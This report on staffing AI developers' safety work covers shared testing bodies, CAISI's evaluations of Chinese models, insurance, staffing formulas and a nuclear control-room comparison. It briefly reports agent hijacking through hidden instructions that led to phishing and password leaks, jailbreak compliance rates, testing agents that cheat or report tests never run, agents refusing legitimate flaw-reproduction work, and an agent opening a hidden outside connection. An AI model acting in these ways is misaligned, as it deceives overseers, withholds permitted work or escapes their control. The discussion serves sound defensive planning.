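A small developer can install the same test software as a large one and still have nobody who can interpret a model's score on a virology test. Industry bodies, outside testers and public institutes employ or fund people with that expertise. But they don't help every developer, and a developer remains responsible for its model even when someone else tests it.

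### Why developers under-invest in shared expertise

Suppose a new test for biological risk costs €200,000 to build and is worth €50,000 to each of ten developers, and that once one developer has paid for it, the others can use it for free. The test is worth €500,000 to the group, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose €150,000. In general, work that costs *c* and is worth *b* to each of *n* developers is worth doing when *nb* > *c*, but a developer will pay for it alone only when *b* > *c*. This assumes that developers don't lose customers when their rivals become safer. In practice they may well lose some, which makes paying alone even less attractive.

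Accidents create a similar problem, because the public and legislators may blame the whole industry for one company's mistake. Suppose there are *n* companies, and an accident costs the company responsible *L* and each of the others *d*. A precaution that lowers the chance of an accident by *p* is worth *pL* to the company that takes it and *p*(*L* + (*n* − 1)*d*) to the industry. With ten companies, *L* at €50 million, *d* at €10 million and *p* at one percentage point, the precaution is worth €500,000 to the company and €1.4 million to the industry. A company that considered only its own losses would not spend €1 million on it. The gap is wider still if we count harm to the public that the company doesn't have to pay for.

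In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that both problems affect frontier AI. Safety research has high upfront costs and helps competitors, and an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage every developer's reputation. The argument rests on economic theory and cases from other industries, so it doesn't show how large the shortfall is. Trout adds that competition does encourage some safety work, because a company that stops its chatbot from inventing facts gains customers. Companies have much less commercial reason to study rare catastrophes, which may be why followers report so few dangerous-capability evaluations.

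Developers can also under-invest in safety because their customers receive much of the benefit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing companies that build products on it, all maximising profit. Competition generally leads the product companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because it isn't paid for all the value its safety work creates for others. The model has only one provider, so it doesn't cover rivals copying each other's tests, but it does describe the position of a developer like Mistral that sells mainly to businesses.

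The usual remedy is to share the cost, through membership fees, through a tester that spreads its methods over many clients, or through taxes.

| | Industry body | Outside tester | Public institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it provides | Guidance, research grants, shared information on threats | A test of the developer's own model | Tests, methods and free software |
| Who can use it | Anyone for publications, members for private information | Any developer the tester has time for | Mostly developers the institute chooses |
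| Cost | Membership fees | About €58,000 to €113,000 per evaluation, plus staff time | Usually staff time only |
| Confidentiality | Members' agreement | Contract | Agreement with the institute, or none if it tests public weights |
| Independence | Weak, since members pay and govern | Moderate, since the developer usually pays | Strong towards companies, weaker towards the government |

The tester's prices are The Future Society's estimates from 2023.

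### Can a follower join the Frontier Model Forum?

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that large AI companies set up in 2023 to work on severe risks, mainly from weapons and cyberattacks. Its *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the news list in the Forum's *Publications* includes no announcements of new members since then.

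Members of the Frontier Model Forum need the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, but the Forum defines "frontier" fairly loosely. According to its *Our mission*, a model qualifies if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on either general benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. A developer less than a year behind the leaders could therefore meet this definition. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind when the US government tested it, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about six months behind, so both seem to qualify. Mistral Large 4 might qualify on its cybersecurity results. Apertus was about two years behind at its launch, so it would not qualify.

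The safety criteria are harder for these companies to meet, so those that most need the Forum's expertise are the least likely to get in. A member must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing severe risks, show that its safety reviews can delay a release, and support research that includes outside evaluations. Z.ai and Mistral had no published safety framework in June 2026, so they would fail the first requirement.

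Members must also commit to funding the Forum for at least three years. The Forum doesn't publish the fees that fund it, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $3 million for the 2025 financial year. If six members split that equally, each would pay $500,000, enough for between three and four full-time employees at the €120,000 assumed earlier. The Forum may well charge small companies less, but if it doesn't, most of them would do better to hire staff instead.

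Most of what the Forum produces is public. Its technical reports cover capability assessments, safeguards and third-party testing, and its 2026 briefs include one on securing AI agents and one on testing for weapons and cyber risks in several languages. It also manages the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which founding members and philanthropists paid for. The fund's first two grant rounds gave about $9.2 million to 23 recipients, an average of $400,000 each. This average is a rough guide to the cost of developing a new method, which few start-ups would pay alone.

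One grant went to SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on practical laboratory problems, some with original photographs. Safety teams outside the Forum can get the test. A second project produced about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons, but at the end of 2025 its developers were still waiting for a review of whether the prompts would be dangerous to release.

Developers outside the Frontier Model Forum don't receive the warnings that its members share privately. Under a March 2025 agreement, described in the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, members tell each other about jailbreaks and other vulnerabilities, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum hopes to involve more of the industry later. For now, a non-member may learn of a jailbreak only when somebody uses it. Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to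 Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) that the three companies also use the Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models' outputs. Chinese developers are therefore especially unlikely to gain access.

### More open groups, and a planned standards body

The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM launched in December 2023, is easier for followers to join. Its founding members included EPFL and ETH Zurich, two of the institutions behind Apertus. ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* noted that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI were missing. A small developer can meet its peers there, but they have less experience testing the most capable models. Technology companies also formed an Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026).

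ROOST, which builds free tools for moderation and reporting, is the easiest of these groups to benefit from because developers can use its software without becoming members. Its tools help with content on a running service rather than with dangerous capabilities.

Competition law is the main legal difficulty for industry bodies. Rivals can usually tell each other about a jailbreak without much risk, but an agreement on release dates or safety budgets could restrict competition. A standard that only the largest companies can afford to meet could also restrict it. A body that publishes its standards and admits any company that meets them is easier to defend than a closed one.

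This will matter if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic go ahead with their plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* disclosed the plan in September 2026, and the companies hope to launch the authority by early 2027, without government oversight. It is modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The authority would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors.

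A list of certified auditors would be valuable to a small company that can't easily judge a tester's quality. But three leading companies would write standards that their smaller competitors might have to follow, and nobody has yet said how the authority would enforce them. Smaller developers should ask for a say in the standards before customers start to require them.

### What an outside tester needs from the developer

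A developer that hires an outside tester still needs time from its own staff. The Future Society's estimates imply 1.5 to 4.5 person-months, much of it spent giving the tester a working model and answering questions. The people who can do this are often the engineers preparing the launch.

Tests by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, show how much the set-up affects results. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff had to work out which compressed version of the model Z.ai's own customers seemed to be using. They used the prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, without which scores fell by 5–10%. They then reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks to make sure they were running the model correctly. A developer can save an outside tester days of this work by preparing a package with:

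- the version that customers will get, and one with refusals and filters reduced as far as possible
- the recommended settings, system prompt and tools
- a few benchmark results that the tester can reproduce
- a list of the safeguards active in each version
- enough computing time, and the name of an engineer who will answer within a day

The developer can protect its trade secrets by hosting the model itself and letting the tester send prompts, without handing over the weights. This is enough for most benchmarks, but not for tests that require fine-tuning. Any user will be able to fine-tune an open-weight model, so the developer of one should give the tester a way to fine-tune it too. The contract also has to cover what happens to dangerous results. A small developer could copy the Forum's reporting scheme for biology, which sorts information into what the public may see, what only trusted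 experts may see and what stays private.

Testers who depend on a developer for fees have a reason not to upset it. The two sides can reduce this conflict of interest by agreeing on the list of tests before anyone sees a result, and by giving the tester the right to publish at least a summary. If the tester finds a serious fault, the developer should get time to fix it before the tester publishes, but should not be able to block publication.

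A good test result also doesn't transfer responsibility to the tester. The tester usually examines one version of the model for a few weeks, on subjects named in the contract. The developer may change the model afterwards, or find that customers use it in ways nobody tested. Under the EU AI Act, the provider keeps its legal duties, so it needs at least one employee who can read the tester's report critically and tell colleagues if the launch has to wait.

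### What public institutes can offer

CAISI has very little money for its task. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. That implies a UK budget of about $80 million. If CAISI spent all its money on evaluations at The Future Society's higher price, it could afford fewer than ninety a year and would have nothing left for research or standards. A public institute with so little money will naturally concentrate on the most capable models.

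CAISI has also had two directors leave this year. The first lost the job in April within days of starting, and the second resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been filling in. By August, Congress was asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would answer to two White House officials.

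Critics told the Associated Press that CAISI might now soften its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. A US House committee has backed a bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make CAISI more stable, but wouldn't by itself make it independent of the White House.

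Access is also uneven. As of early September, the White House had not published its rules for reviewing frontier models. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had largely been left out. A small company can't prepare a model for a review whose rules it hasn't seen.

The UK AI Security Institute is better funded and is probably more useful to a small developer, if only because it publishes free evaluation software. It also tests models directly. With CAISI, it has compared a Chinese model with American ones whose outer safeguards were switched off. The public can't use those versions, so the American companies must have cooperated. Start-ups don't seem to be able to get comparable testing on request.

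Smaller companies can ask the EU's AI Office for help with monitoring after launch, but because it can also fine them, some will hesitate to describe a problem they haven't solved. Even the 100-person safety unit that the Code's chairs proposed would have to supervise every systemic-risk model on the European market, so the office is unlikely to run developers' evaluations for them.

Institutes in Asia have tested models in regional languages, which small developers need but rarely pay for. In 2025 Singapore's institute led a joint exercise with other countries that tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Cantonese. Each country could contribute native speakers whom no single developer would have hired. For a company like Sarvam, a shared set of prompts checked by local speakers may be more useful than another English benchmark. The company would still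 have to run the prompts on its own model and fix any problems that turned up.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI has published tests of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. It ran at least two of the models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, on servers it rented itself. These tests are the best public example of how much a tester can learn without help from the developer's staff.

| Model | Report | Design | Main result |
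|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | 19 benchmarks, with four American models for comparison | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 9 benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind the leading American models |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 9 capability benchmarks, plus tests of safeguards and of agents' security | 21.4% on an exploit-writing test, against 40.7% for GPT-5.5 |
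| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | The same exploit-writing test and a simulated attack on a company network | 32% on the exploit-writing test, and 17 of 32 steps in the attack on average |

The first evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents based on the American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and handed over users' passwords. CAISI later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was only modestly more capable than DeepSeek V3.1.

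The evaluation of V4 Pro shows why outside testing is useful. DeepSeek's own results put the model about level with American models that were two months old, but CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. The two sets of results were closest on well-known benchmarks. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek could not have trained its model on those questions or chosen them to make the model look good.

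To combine the benchmarks, CAISI treats models like students and tasks like exam questions. It assumes that each model has a single level of ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that the model solves the task with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then estimates the values that best fit all the results, weighting each field equally. It converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

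An overall ability score can hide a model's strength in one field. GLM-5.2 matched an American model from December 2025 overall, six months before its own release, but its cyber ability matched a model from February 2026. Z.ai had published no cyber results with the model, so CAISI's test supplied the missing measurement of a dangerous capability.

The safeguard results for GLM-5.2 were mixed. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build a working exploit step by step without stating a bad purpose. Mistral's refusal rate for Large 4 has the same weakness. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, but none of the public hijacking attacks worked on it.

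Kimi K3 was harder to test. Moonshot released it as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only some of their usual cyber tests, which made the estimate of its overall cyber ability less certain. In the exploit test, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious result, while the strongest models did so in 20 of 41 cases on average. It did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this is evidence of a threat to small and badly protected companies rather than to well-defended organisations such as banks.

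A tester working from published weights can't check everything a developer does for safety. CAISI didn't test the filters on Z.ai's own service or see the company's account monitoring, training data or incident response. It also left GLM-5.2's refusal training intact, although anyone can remove it. Its safeguard results therefore measure how easily people can misuse the model through prompts alone.

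CAISI's independence can also be questioned. When the first DeepSeek results came out, the US commerce secretary announced that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI dangerous. But CAISI's numbers seem more trustworthy than the press statements around them, because it chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results and reported that the model was cheaper to run than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks.

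These reports also help other developers. A follower's argument that its model adds little risk depends on comparing it with a well-tested open model, and GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are now two of the better ones. The exploit test, ExploitBench, is public and uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Mistral could run Large 4 on it to fill the largest gap in its published cyber results. It would have to run the comparison model too, because small differences in method affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint one two weeks later.

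### Government evaluators inside companies

Hungary has proposed placing government evaluators inside AI companies in the EU, and the draft SAFE AI Act would do the same in the United States. These evaluators could check most of what CAISI couldn't see in GLM-5.2. They could search the training data for leaked test questions, read the logs of internal use and find out whether monitoring was switched on. It was not switched on during the OpenAI evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach.

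Few people are available to do this work. Placing two evaluators in each of 20 companies would cost €4.8 million a year at the salary assumed earlier, roughly half of CAISI's budget, and American specialists usually cost more. The companies compete for the same people and can pay them more. Evaluators who hope to be hired by a company they evaluate may not want to delay its launch.

Companies will also worry about trade secrets, especially if an official who has seen them later moves to a competitor. Confidentiality rules and a waiting period before such a move would help, but a waiting period makes the job less attractive to the few people qualified for it.

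For most non-frontier developers, a permanent evaluator would be excessive. In a company of forty, the official would take up much of the time of the one or two people who do safety work. A visit of two or three weeks before a major release would give a small developer most of the benefit and let one evaluator cover a dozen or more companies a year. A permanent post makes more sense where a company trains or uses dangerous models internally long before it releases them.

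### Insurers as a source of expertise

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to understand them. According to Trout, insurers in other industries audit clients, charge riskier ones more, refuse cover to those that ignore safety standards, and fund safety research. A small developer might get advice from specialists who have seen incidents at several companies.

Insurance also makes clients less careful, because the insurer pays for part of the damage. In Trout's analysis, insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer prevents more harm than this carelessness causes. Trout expects insurance to work best for catastrophes that mainly hurt people who aren't the company's customers, since customers already punish a company for a bad product.

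Small developers have a particular reason to neglect catastrophes, because they can't lose more than they own. Trout considers it plausible that a $20 billion liability would bankrupt start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere. Mistral has grown since, but $20 billion is still 50 times the revenue run rate it passed in 2025. An insurance premium based on the model's risk would make such a company pay something for the danger in advance. But Trout doesn't think this limit on losses is the industry's most important problem, and puts at least as much weight on the race for market share.

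Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its clients, to cover a few major developers for catastrophes. Because the insurer would pay for an accident at any of them, it would have a direct interest in funding tests that all of them could use, which developers acting alone fail to do. But Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear unless the law requires developers to buy cover, and smaller developers might be left out, as they are from the Frontier Model Forum.

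Insurers also have a conflict of interest. Trout cites critics who have found insurers underpricing risks to win business, and encouraging clients to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although it didn't fund the article. A developer that hopes to get expertise from its insurer should ask before signing whether anyone will test the model or whether the premium depends only on a questionnaire.

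## Working out a staffing level and checking it

Outside testers, industry bodies and free tools can take over some of a developer's safety work, but its own staff have to do the rest. A developer can estimate how many people that takes by adding up a year's work in person-months and dividing by what one person can do. The year's work is

*W* = *F* + *rV* + *M* − *S*

and the number of people needed is

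max(*W*/*h*, *R*)

where

- *F* is fixed yearly work on policy and reporting
- *r* is the number of releases a year
- *V* is the work for each release
- *M* is a year of monitoring and incident response
- *S* is the work that shared tools save, less the time spent installing, adapting and checking them
- *h* is the number of productive person-months in one person's year
- *R* is the smallest number of people that keeps separate roles separate and covers absences

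*F*, *V*, *M* and *S* are in person-months. A reasonable value for *h* is 10, because the 1,700 working hours a year assumed earlier come to ten months of 170 hours. Holidays, illness and training take up the other two months.

A developer can find *R* by listing the functions that must not stop when someone is away and counting two people for each. Some of these people may also have other duties. A developer with six person-months of safety work a year and an *R* of 2 could manage with one part-time safety employee and an engineer trained to stand in.

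### Three worked cases

The three companies below are invented. The first has 60 employees and hosts a model that serves one region and is well behind the leading models. The second has 300 employees, hosts models and publishes weights. The third has 1,000 employees and a systemic-risk model that is strong at cyberattacks. The first makes two releases a year, and the other two make three each.

| Person-months | 60 employees | 300 employees | 1,000 employees |
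|---|---|---|---|
| Legal documents and regulators' requests | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Safety framework and its reviews | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Written procedures, records and training | 1 | 7 | 13 |
| Total *F* | 6 | 15 | 36 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 1.5 | 5 | 33 |
| Helping outside testers | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Safeguards, and attacks on them | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Release report and decision | 1 | 1 | 4 |
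| Total *V*, for each release | 5 | 12 | 50 |
| Reviewing flagged use and complaints | 5 | 14 | 30 |
| Maintaining filters | 1 | 5 | 18 |
| Incident response and on-call cover | 1 | 5 | 52 |
| Security of weights and accounts | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| Total *M* | 8 | 30 | 120 |
| Saved by policy templates | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Saved by test software and shared tests | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| Saved by monitoring tools | 1 | 3 | 4 |
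| Total *S* | 6 | 16 | 36 |

In the first company, two people share all the safety work, so *R* is 2. The second needs a pair for testing and a pair for monitoring and incidents, which makes 4. The third also needs an executive who oversees the risk work without running research or products, and a deputy, which makes 6. The results are:

- 60 employees: 6 + 2 × 5 + 8 − 6 = 18 person-months, or 1.8 people, which rounds up to 2
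- 300 employees: 15 + 3 × 12 + 30 − 16 = 65 person-months, or 6.5 people, which rounds up to 7
- 1,000 employees: 36 + 3 × 50 + 120 − 36 = 270 person-months, or 27 people

These teams are 3.3%, 2.3% and 2.7% of their companies, not far below the 3.4% average for frontier companies. The percentages happen to be close to that average because of the inputs used. If the company of 1,000 had the same models and customers as the company of 300, it would need about seven safety staff, or 0.7%.

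### Which inputs have a source

Most of the numbers in the table are assumptions, and a developer should replace them with its own records once it has them. A few have some outside support. The 52 person-months of incident cover correspond to the 5.2 FTE needed to staff one desk around the clock. The seven person-months for procedures in the second case match CEPS's figure for the cost of maintaining a quality system. The five person-months for reviewing flags in the first case are enough for about 1,400 conversations a day, if the filter flags at the same rate as the general Mistral model did on Bluesky and each flag takes a minute to review.

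The Code of Practice determines part of the third company's reporting work. According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a provider must update the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a better one is due in less than a month. After a serious incident, it must send the AI Office an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. An incident that takes six months to resolve would require about eight reports.

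Testing before release is the most important input to estimate correctly, but there is little evidence to base the estimate on. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations but doesn't specify a team size. With two people on each of its four main risks for that long, testing would take about eight person-months. That is a minimum for a systemic-risk model, since a single difficult field can take longer.

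The Future Society's estimate gives a team size too. It implies 16.5 person-months of a developer's own time for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, including help for an outside tester. For a model at the systemic-risk threshold, it implies 20 person-months of internal evaluation, plus up to 4.5 for helping the tester. Using these figures for the first two rows of *V* changes the results in opposite directions:

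- 300 employees: *V* rises from 12 to 22, *W* to 95, and the team from 7 people to 10
- 1,000 employees: *V* falls from 50 to 37, *W* to 231, and the team from 27 people to just over 23

For the company of 300, seven people are probably enough if screening shows that its model is clearly weaker than public models in most dangerous fields. Otherwise, ten is safer. For the company of 1,000, the higher figure seems better. The Future Society made its estimate in 2023, before models could carry out long cyberattacks as agents, and testing an agent properly takes more work than asking a chatbot questions.

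### What changes the answer

| Safety staff needed | 60 employees | 300 employees | 1,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 2 | 7 | 27 |
| Twice as many releases | 3 | 11 | 42 |
| No shared tools | 3 | 9 | 31 |
| Twice as much monitoring | 3 | 10 | 39 |

The number of releases matters most for the largest company, because each one takes 50 person-months. The figure of 42 is slightly too high, because it keeps *S* fixed even though shared test software saves time on every release. If that saving doubled as well, the company would need 39 people.

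Shared tools matter proportionally more to the smallest company, which would need three people instead of two without them. It could lose them if volunteers stopped maintaining a test library, or if the library's questions leaked into training data and made the scores meaningless. The company would also need three people if it used the Shieldstral filter at its default setting, because reviewing the same 1,400 conversations would take about 17 person-months instead of five.

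The calculation also gives an average over the year, but release work comes in bursts. At the company of 1,000, the 27 people provide 22.5 productive person-months each month. Policy work and monitoring take 12.5 of these after savings, which leaves ten for releases. A release takes 40 person-months after savings, so the team needs four months for each. If the company has only two months between finishing a model and launching it, the team can do only half the work.

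The company can do some of the other half earlier, by building tests while the model is still training and trying them on unfinished versions. METR suggests light checks after each phase of post-training and before giving the model new tools. The company should start arranging outside testing at least eight weeks before launch, because a public call for testers under the Code might stay open for 20 business days and the tests themselves could take another 20.

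### When to release less or later

Of all the inputs, the number of releases is the easiest to change quickly. Suppose the company of 1,000 has only 20 safety staff, who can do 200 person-months of work a year. Policy and monitoring take 150 after savings, and each release takes 40:

(200 − 150) ÷ 40 = 1.25

The team can properly support one release a year, with some time left for a minor update. Cancelling two releases would be much faster than hiring seven experienced people, which could take most of a year.

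Releasing less can also mean combining two versions into one, hosting a model without publishing its weights, or leaving out the tools that make it dangerous. A company that can't afford to test a strong cyber model every year shouldn't train its models for cyberattacks. The smallest company would gain less from releasing less, because it still needs two people to cover absences even if dropping from two releases to one cuts its work to 15 person-months. Those two people would have more time to do the work well.

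A developer should delay a launch when important tests are unfinished, when a safeguard has failed and the repair needs retesting, or when the only person who can interpret a result is away. If the delay would keep customers on an older, less safe model, the developer can release the safety fix first and hold back the new capabilities.

### Whom to hire first

The first hire should be someone who can test the model and explain the results to management. Until someone has done that, the company can't tell whether it needs two safety staff or ten. If it hires a policy specialist first, it may end up with good documents but still not have tested the model.

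The second hire depends on how the company releases its models. If it hosts them, it needs an engineer who can build filters and investigate misuse. If it mainly publishes weights, a second tester is more useful, because the company can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. The two hires should each learn enough of the other's job to cover it for a few weeks.

After that, a growing company should add an incident responder and then a security engineer. It should employ a specialist in a dangerous field once its models come close to the best public ones there. A full-time policy or legal employee makes sense when the company expects to have a systemic-risk model, which brings regular reports to the AI Office and questions from it. Such a company should also appoint the executive for risk early, because evaluators who have reported to the head of research for two years may be hard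 to make independent.

A safety framework can help a developer decide when to hire. Under METR's template, a developer forecasts when its models will reach the next risk tier, giving dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. It should plan its hiring around the 10% date. If that date is four months away and finding a cyber specialist takes six, the company is already late, even if the 50% date is a year away.

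Many roles can be part-time or contracted. A law firm can draft the copyright policy, an agency can supply content reviewers, and a biologist can work for a few weeks before a release. Smaller companies can also ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. Three people should be employees: the one who recommends whether to release, the one who knows how the company trained the model, and the one who decides whether an event is an incident. A contractor in one of these roles may be busy with another client when needed.

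### Who can delay a release

At least one person who isn't in charge of research or products must be able to delay a launch. Even large companies leave it unclear who has this power. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that it could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. At OpenAI, leadership could override the Safety Advisory Group, and the institute recommended removing that power.

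In a company of 60, the chief executive will probably make the final decision whatever the policy says. A workable rule is that the safety lead can delay any launch for two weeks without anyone's agreement. After that, the chief executive can go ahead, but has to send written reasons to a board member. The deputy should have the same power when the lead is away, because otherwise the company may start scheduling launches during the lead's holidays.

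The safety lead's pay shouldn't depend on the launch date. The Code's indicators of a healthy risk culture include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and enough independence for the staff who assess risk.

### Staffing minimums in nuclear control rooms

No AI law sets a minimum number of safety staff, but American nuclear plants have had one since 1983. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced it after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Before that, according to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026), a plant needed only one licensed operator at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call.

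NEI's *Control Room Staffing for Small Reactors* (2011), a position paper from the industry's trade association, reproduces the table of minimums. On each shift, a plant with one reactor needs two senior operators and two operators if the reactor is running, or one of each if it is shut down. Two reactors running from one control room need two senior operators and three operators. The NRC also expects enough licensed staff for five shift rotations, so a plant with four people on duty needs to employ at least 20. That is five per position, close to the 5.2 FTE per desk in the third case.

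The table worked for large reactors, whose operators have to act during an accident. It did not fit a plant designed by the American company NuScale, with up to 12 small reactors in one pool and a single control room. The table doesn't cover more than two reactors in one control room, and a separate rule requires an operator at the controls of each fuelled reactor, which would have meant up to 12 people at the controls of a 600-megawatt plant.

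NuScale proposed six operators in 2015 and tested the plan in a simulator. The NRC accepted it and wrote the number into its *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023), so a plant with this design no longer needs an exemption to run with six. NuScale had already asked in 2020 to use only three operators and to drop the engineer who advises the crew on each shift. The NRC approved this plan in May 2021, although a plant using it would still need an exemption. NuScale (2021) published the plan together with the NRC's evaluation.

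The evaluation counts a minimum crew as enough only if it succeeds at the hardest tasks in realistic conditions, including several problems at once. NuScale wrote three new simulator scenarios for the crew of three. One involved damage to a reactor core, one combined a severe event at one reactor with trouble at another, and one affected all the reactors together. The company also made some of the automation fail. Observers measured whether the operators finished each task in time, their workload, and whether they understood the state of the plant. The operators completed everything except one administrative task, which they had sensibly put aside to deal with an emergency.

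The approval depends on the plant's design. The safety analysis can't rely on operators to control the accidents the plant was designed for. In rarer accidents, only two human actions can be important, and one person must be able to do either from the control room. If a new version of the plant doesn't meet these conditions, the company has to evaluate the staffing again.

NuScale got approval for a smaller crew by demonstrating that its reactors need less human intervention. The size of the company was irrelevant. An AI developer could make a similar case for a small team by showing that its model is weak or that it can withdraw the model quickly. The developer would have to make the case again for any new version that is much more capable.

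The NRC has since moved away from fixed numbers for new designs. According to its 2026 guidance, the old table could require too many operators for some plants and too few for others, so applicants under the new rules propose and justify their own minimum. They must also explain how the crew will get engineering advice, including how fast the expert will respond and what plant information the expert can see. A developer that relies on an outside biologist or security specialist could likewise specify response times and access to information in the contract.

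The comparison with control room crews fits monitoring better than release work, because crews watch a running machine and train for known accidents, while evaluators look for abilities that nobody may have seen before. But a developer can copy the simulator test with a drill. In the week before a launch, managers could take one safety employee off duty, report an invented break-in by one of the company's agents, and add a failed safeguard test. If the team can't both send a first incident report within the Code's five days and finish the launch tests, it is too small or the launch is too early.

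### How much testing AI agents can do

Automation made NuScale's small crew possible, and AI agents could likewise make a small safety testing team possible. An agent can write test code, run thousands of attacks overnight, try different prompts and tools to bring out the model's full ability, and sort the results for a person to read. The Code allows automated tests for the lighter checks between full assessments, but requires qualified evaluation teams for the full assessments themselves. METR's template similarly starts with automated screening and moves to more intensive work when the results look worrying.

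In its review of NuScale's reactor design, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted that automation can reduce operators' errors and workload but can also create new kinds of error, some caused by the automation itself and some by how operators interact with it.

AI testers can give misleading results. Gray Swan found that some models cheat on ordinary tasks, and an agent that cheats might report a test it never ran. An agent can also refuse a task, as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did when asked to reproduce software flaws. If a developer used such an agent to write attacks against the developer's own model, a refusal could be mistaken for evidence that the model is safe.

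People therefore have to read some of the transcripts. Under the Code, a provider's report to the AI Office includes at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. That is enough to show what a test looked like, but not to find rare faults. If 5% of runs have gone wrong, the chance that at least one faulty run appears among *n* random transcripts is

1 − 0.95^*n*

which is 23% for five transcripts and 95% for 60. At 15 minutes each, 60 transcripts take 15 hours. For 20 evaluations that comes to 300 hours, or about 1.8 person-months for each release. Staff should also read every result that would change the decision to release, however many there are.

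Two further checks take little work. Before using an agent as a tester, staff can plant a weakness in a model and see whether the agent finds it. They can also rerun important tests with an agent based on another company's model, which is less likely to have the same blind spots. Testing agents should have only the permissions they need and should work on an isolated network, because an agent can open a hidden connection to an outside server, as Alibaba's experimental agent did.

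In the third case, testing and safeguards take about 124 person-months a year, of which shared software saves 30. Suppose agents take over 60% of the rest, and reviewing their work costs a quarter of the time they save:

(124 − 30) × 0.6 × 0.75 ≈ 42 person-months

The company would then need 23 people instead of 27. Under the same assumptions, the company of 60 would save less than two person-months and still need two people, though agents might improve its tests.

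Monitoring may offer more savings. An agent that watches alerts at night and wakes an engineer when something looks wrong could replace much of the 52 person-months needed for a staffed desk. But a person still has to decide whether to shut a service down or call an event an incident. OpenAI's responders saw suspicious activity before the Hugging Face breach and misjudged it, so faster alerts alone would not have been enough.

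People must also make the final decision on a release, because an agent can't take responsibility for the result. They can still usefully ask an agent to argue against the launch.

### Signs of too few staff

A developer can have the calculated number of safety staff and still be short-staffed, because the inputs were wrong or other teams keep borrowing those staff. Some signs of a shortage are visible from outside the company.

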